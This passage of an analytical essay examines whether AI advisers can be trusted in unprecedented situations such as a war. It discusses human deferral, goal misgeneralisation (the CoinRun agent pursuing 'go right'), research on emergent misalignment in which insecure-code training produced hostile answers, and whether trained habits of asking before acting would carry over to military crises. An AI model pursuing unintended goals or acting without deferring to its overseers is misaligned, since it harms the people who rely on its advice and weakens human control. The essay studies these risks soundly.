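People sometimes judge well without a precedent. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had never seen a real attack, but he reasoned that the Americans were unlikely to start a nuclear war with so few. He correctly reported a false alarm. His decision shows that a person without relevant experience can still add something, in this case doubt about the machine. But one success can't show that people are good at such decisions, and another officer on the same shift might have decided differently.

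Other reasons to ask a minister have nothing to do with forecasting. The minister may know of a private promise from Washington that appears in no document. Voters can also remove a government that decides badly. The losses in the evacuation table are another reason, because they depend on what Canadians value. No amount of data about wars could show whether an unnecessary evacuation is a tenth as bad as leaving people in a long war.

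Even when it is unsure, an AI can therefore help the minister decide instead of handing over the whole problem with a warning. It could explain that the choice depends on whether the chance of a long war is above 3% or 10%, show how the answer changes if the losses are larger or smaller, and say which of its assumptions has the least support.

An AI that defers a decision to a person needs a rule for what to do until that person replies. If the airports might close within hours, doing nothing until the minister replies amounts to choosing to wait, which is the worst option in a long war. Starting to prepare while the minister decides would mean a loss of only 4 if Mexico turned out to be bluffing.

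An AI also needs to be able to act on its doubts. One of the forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie tested has a supervising model that reviews the work of ten others. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor's explanation noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the system's rules let the supervisor replace the others' forecast only when it was highly confident, and it did so in just 10 of 300 runs. It had no way to request help when it was in doubt.

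### Do trained aims carry over?

An AI could recognise a new situation and understand it well, yet pursue the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves as its developers want in training, but in a new situation it keeps its abilities and pursues a goal they did not intend.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave an early example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards favoured neither goal over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training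 levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

An AI adviser on foreign policy could have the same problem. In ordinary trade disputes, the advice that pleases a minister may nearly always be the advice that serves the country. An AI that had learned to please ministers would then look like one that had learned to serve the country. In a war that the minister badly wanted to win, the two AIs could give opposite advice.

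Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its values do. He reasoned that an AI with false beliefs about ships will make plans that fail, which gives it a reason to correct those beliefs, whereas an AI with the wrong aim can make plans that succeed perfectly and so get no feedback that would correct the aim. The CoinRun agent fits his argument, since it jumped well but ran to the wrong place.

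Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024, on the grounds that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they train on. A model might thus recognise that a massacre is wrong in a war unlike any in its training data, even if it could not work out how to end the war. This argument is stronger on whether a model understands human values than on whether it acts on them.

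Soares's argument is also somewhat weaker for an unprecedented war. Reality can correct a false belief only through feedback, which may come too late in a war that happens once. The AI could still use general skills such as arithmetic and planning, which it has practised elsewhere. But its beliefs about how the US government would respond to a Mexican fleet might be no better tested than its values.

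Training can change a model's conduct far outside the training examples, sometimes for the worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, this effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, so the apparent reason for writing it must have made the difference.

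*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports a more encouraging result from older Claude models. After the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A high score on familiar kinds of dilemma is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave in a war.

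Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in presenting its training as successful. It is compatible with the earlier result from Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that only some kinds of training generalized.

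The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Soares's. Trained values sometimes carry over to new situations, particularly when the training conveys reasons, but developers can't yet predict when. They can test abilities more easily, since they can check whether a proof or a program works. The most convincing test of values would use a situation that the model had never seen and couldn't recognise as a test, and such situations are hard to produce.

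The same uncertainty affects deferral. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the agent's program includes the rule for handing control to a mentor. A language model's habit of asking before it acts usually comes from training, so it may not carry over to new situations either. Developers could test this by leaving every military crisis out of that training, then putting the model in charge of a simulated fleet and seeing whether it still asks before opening fire.
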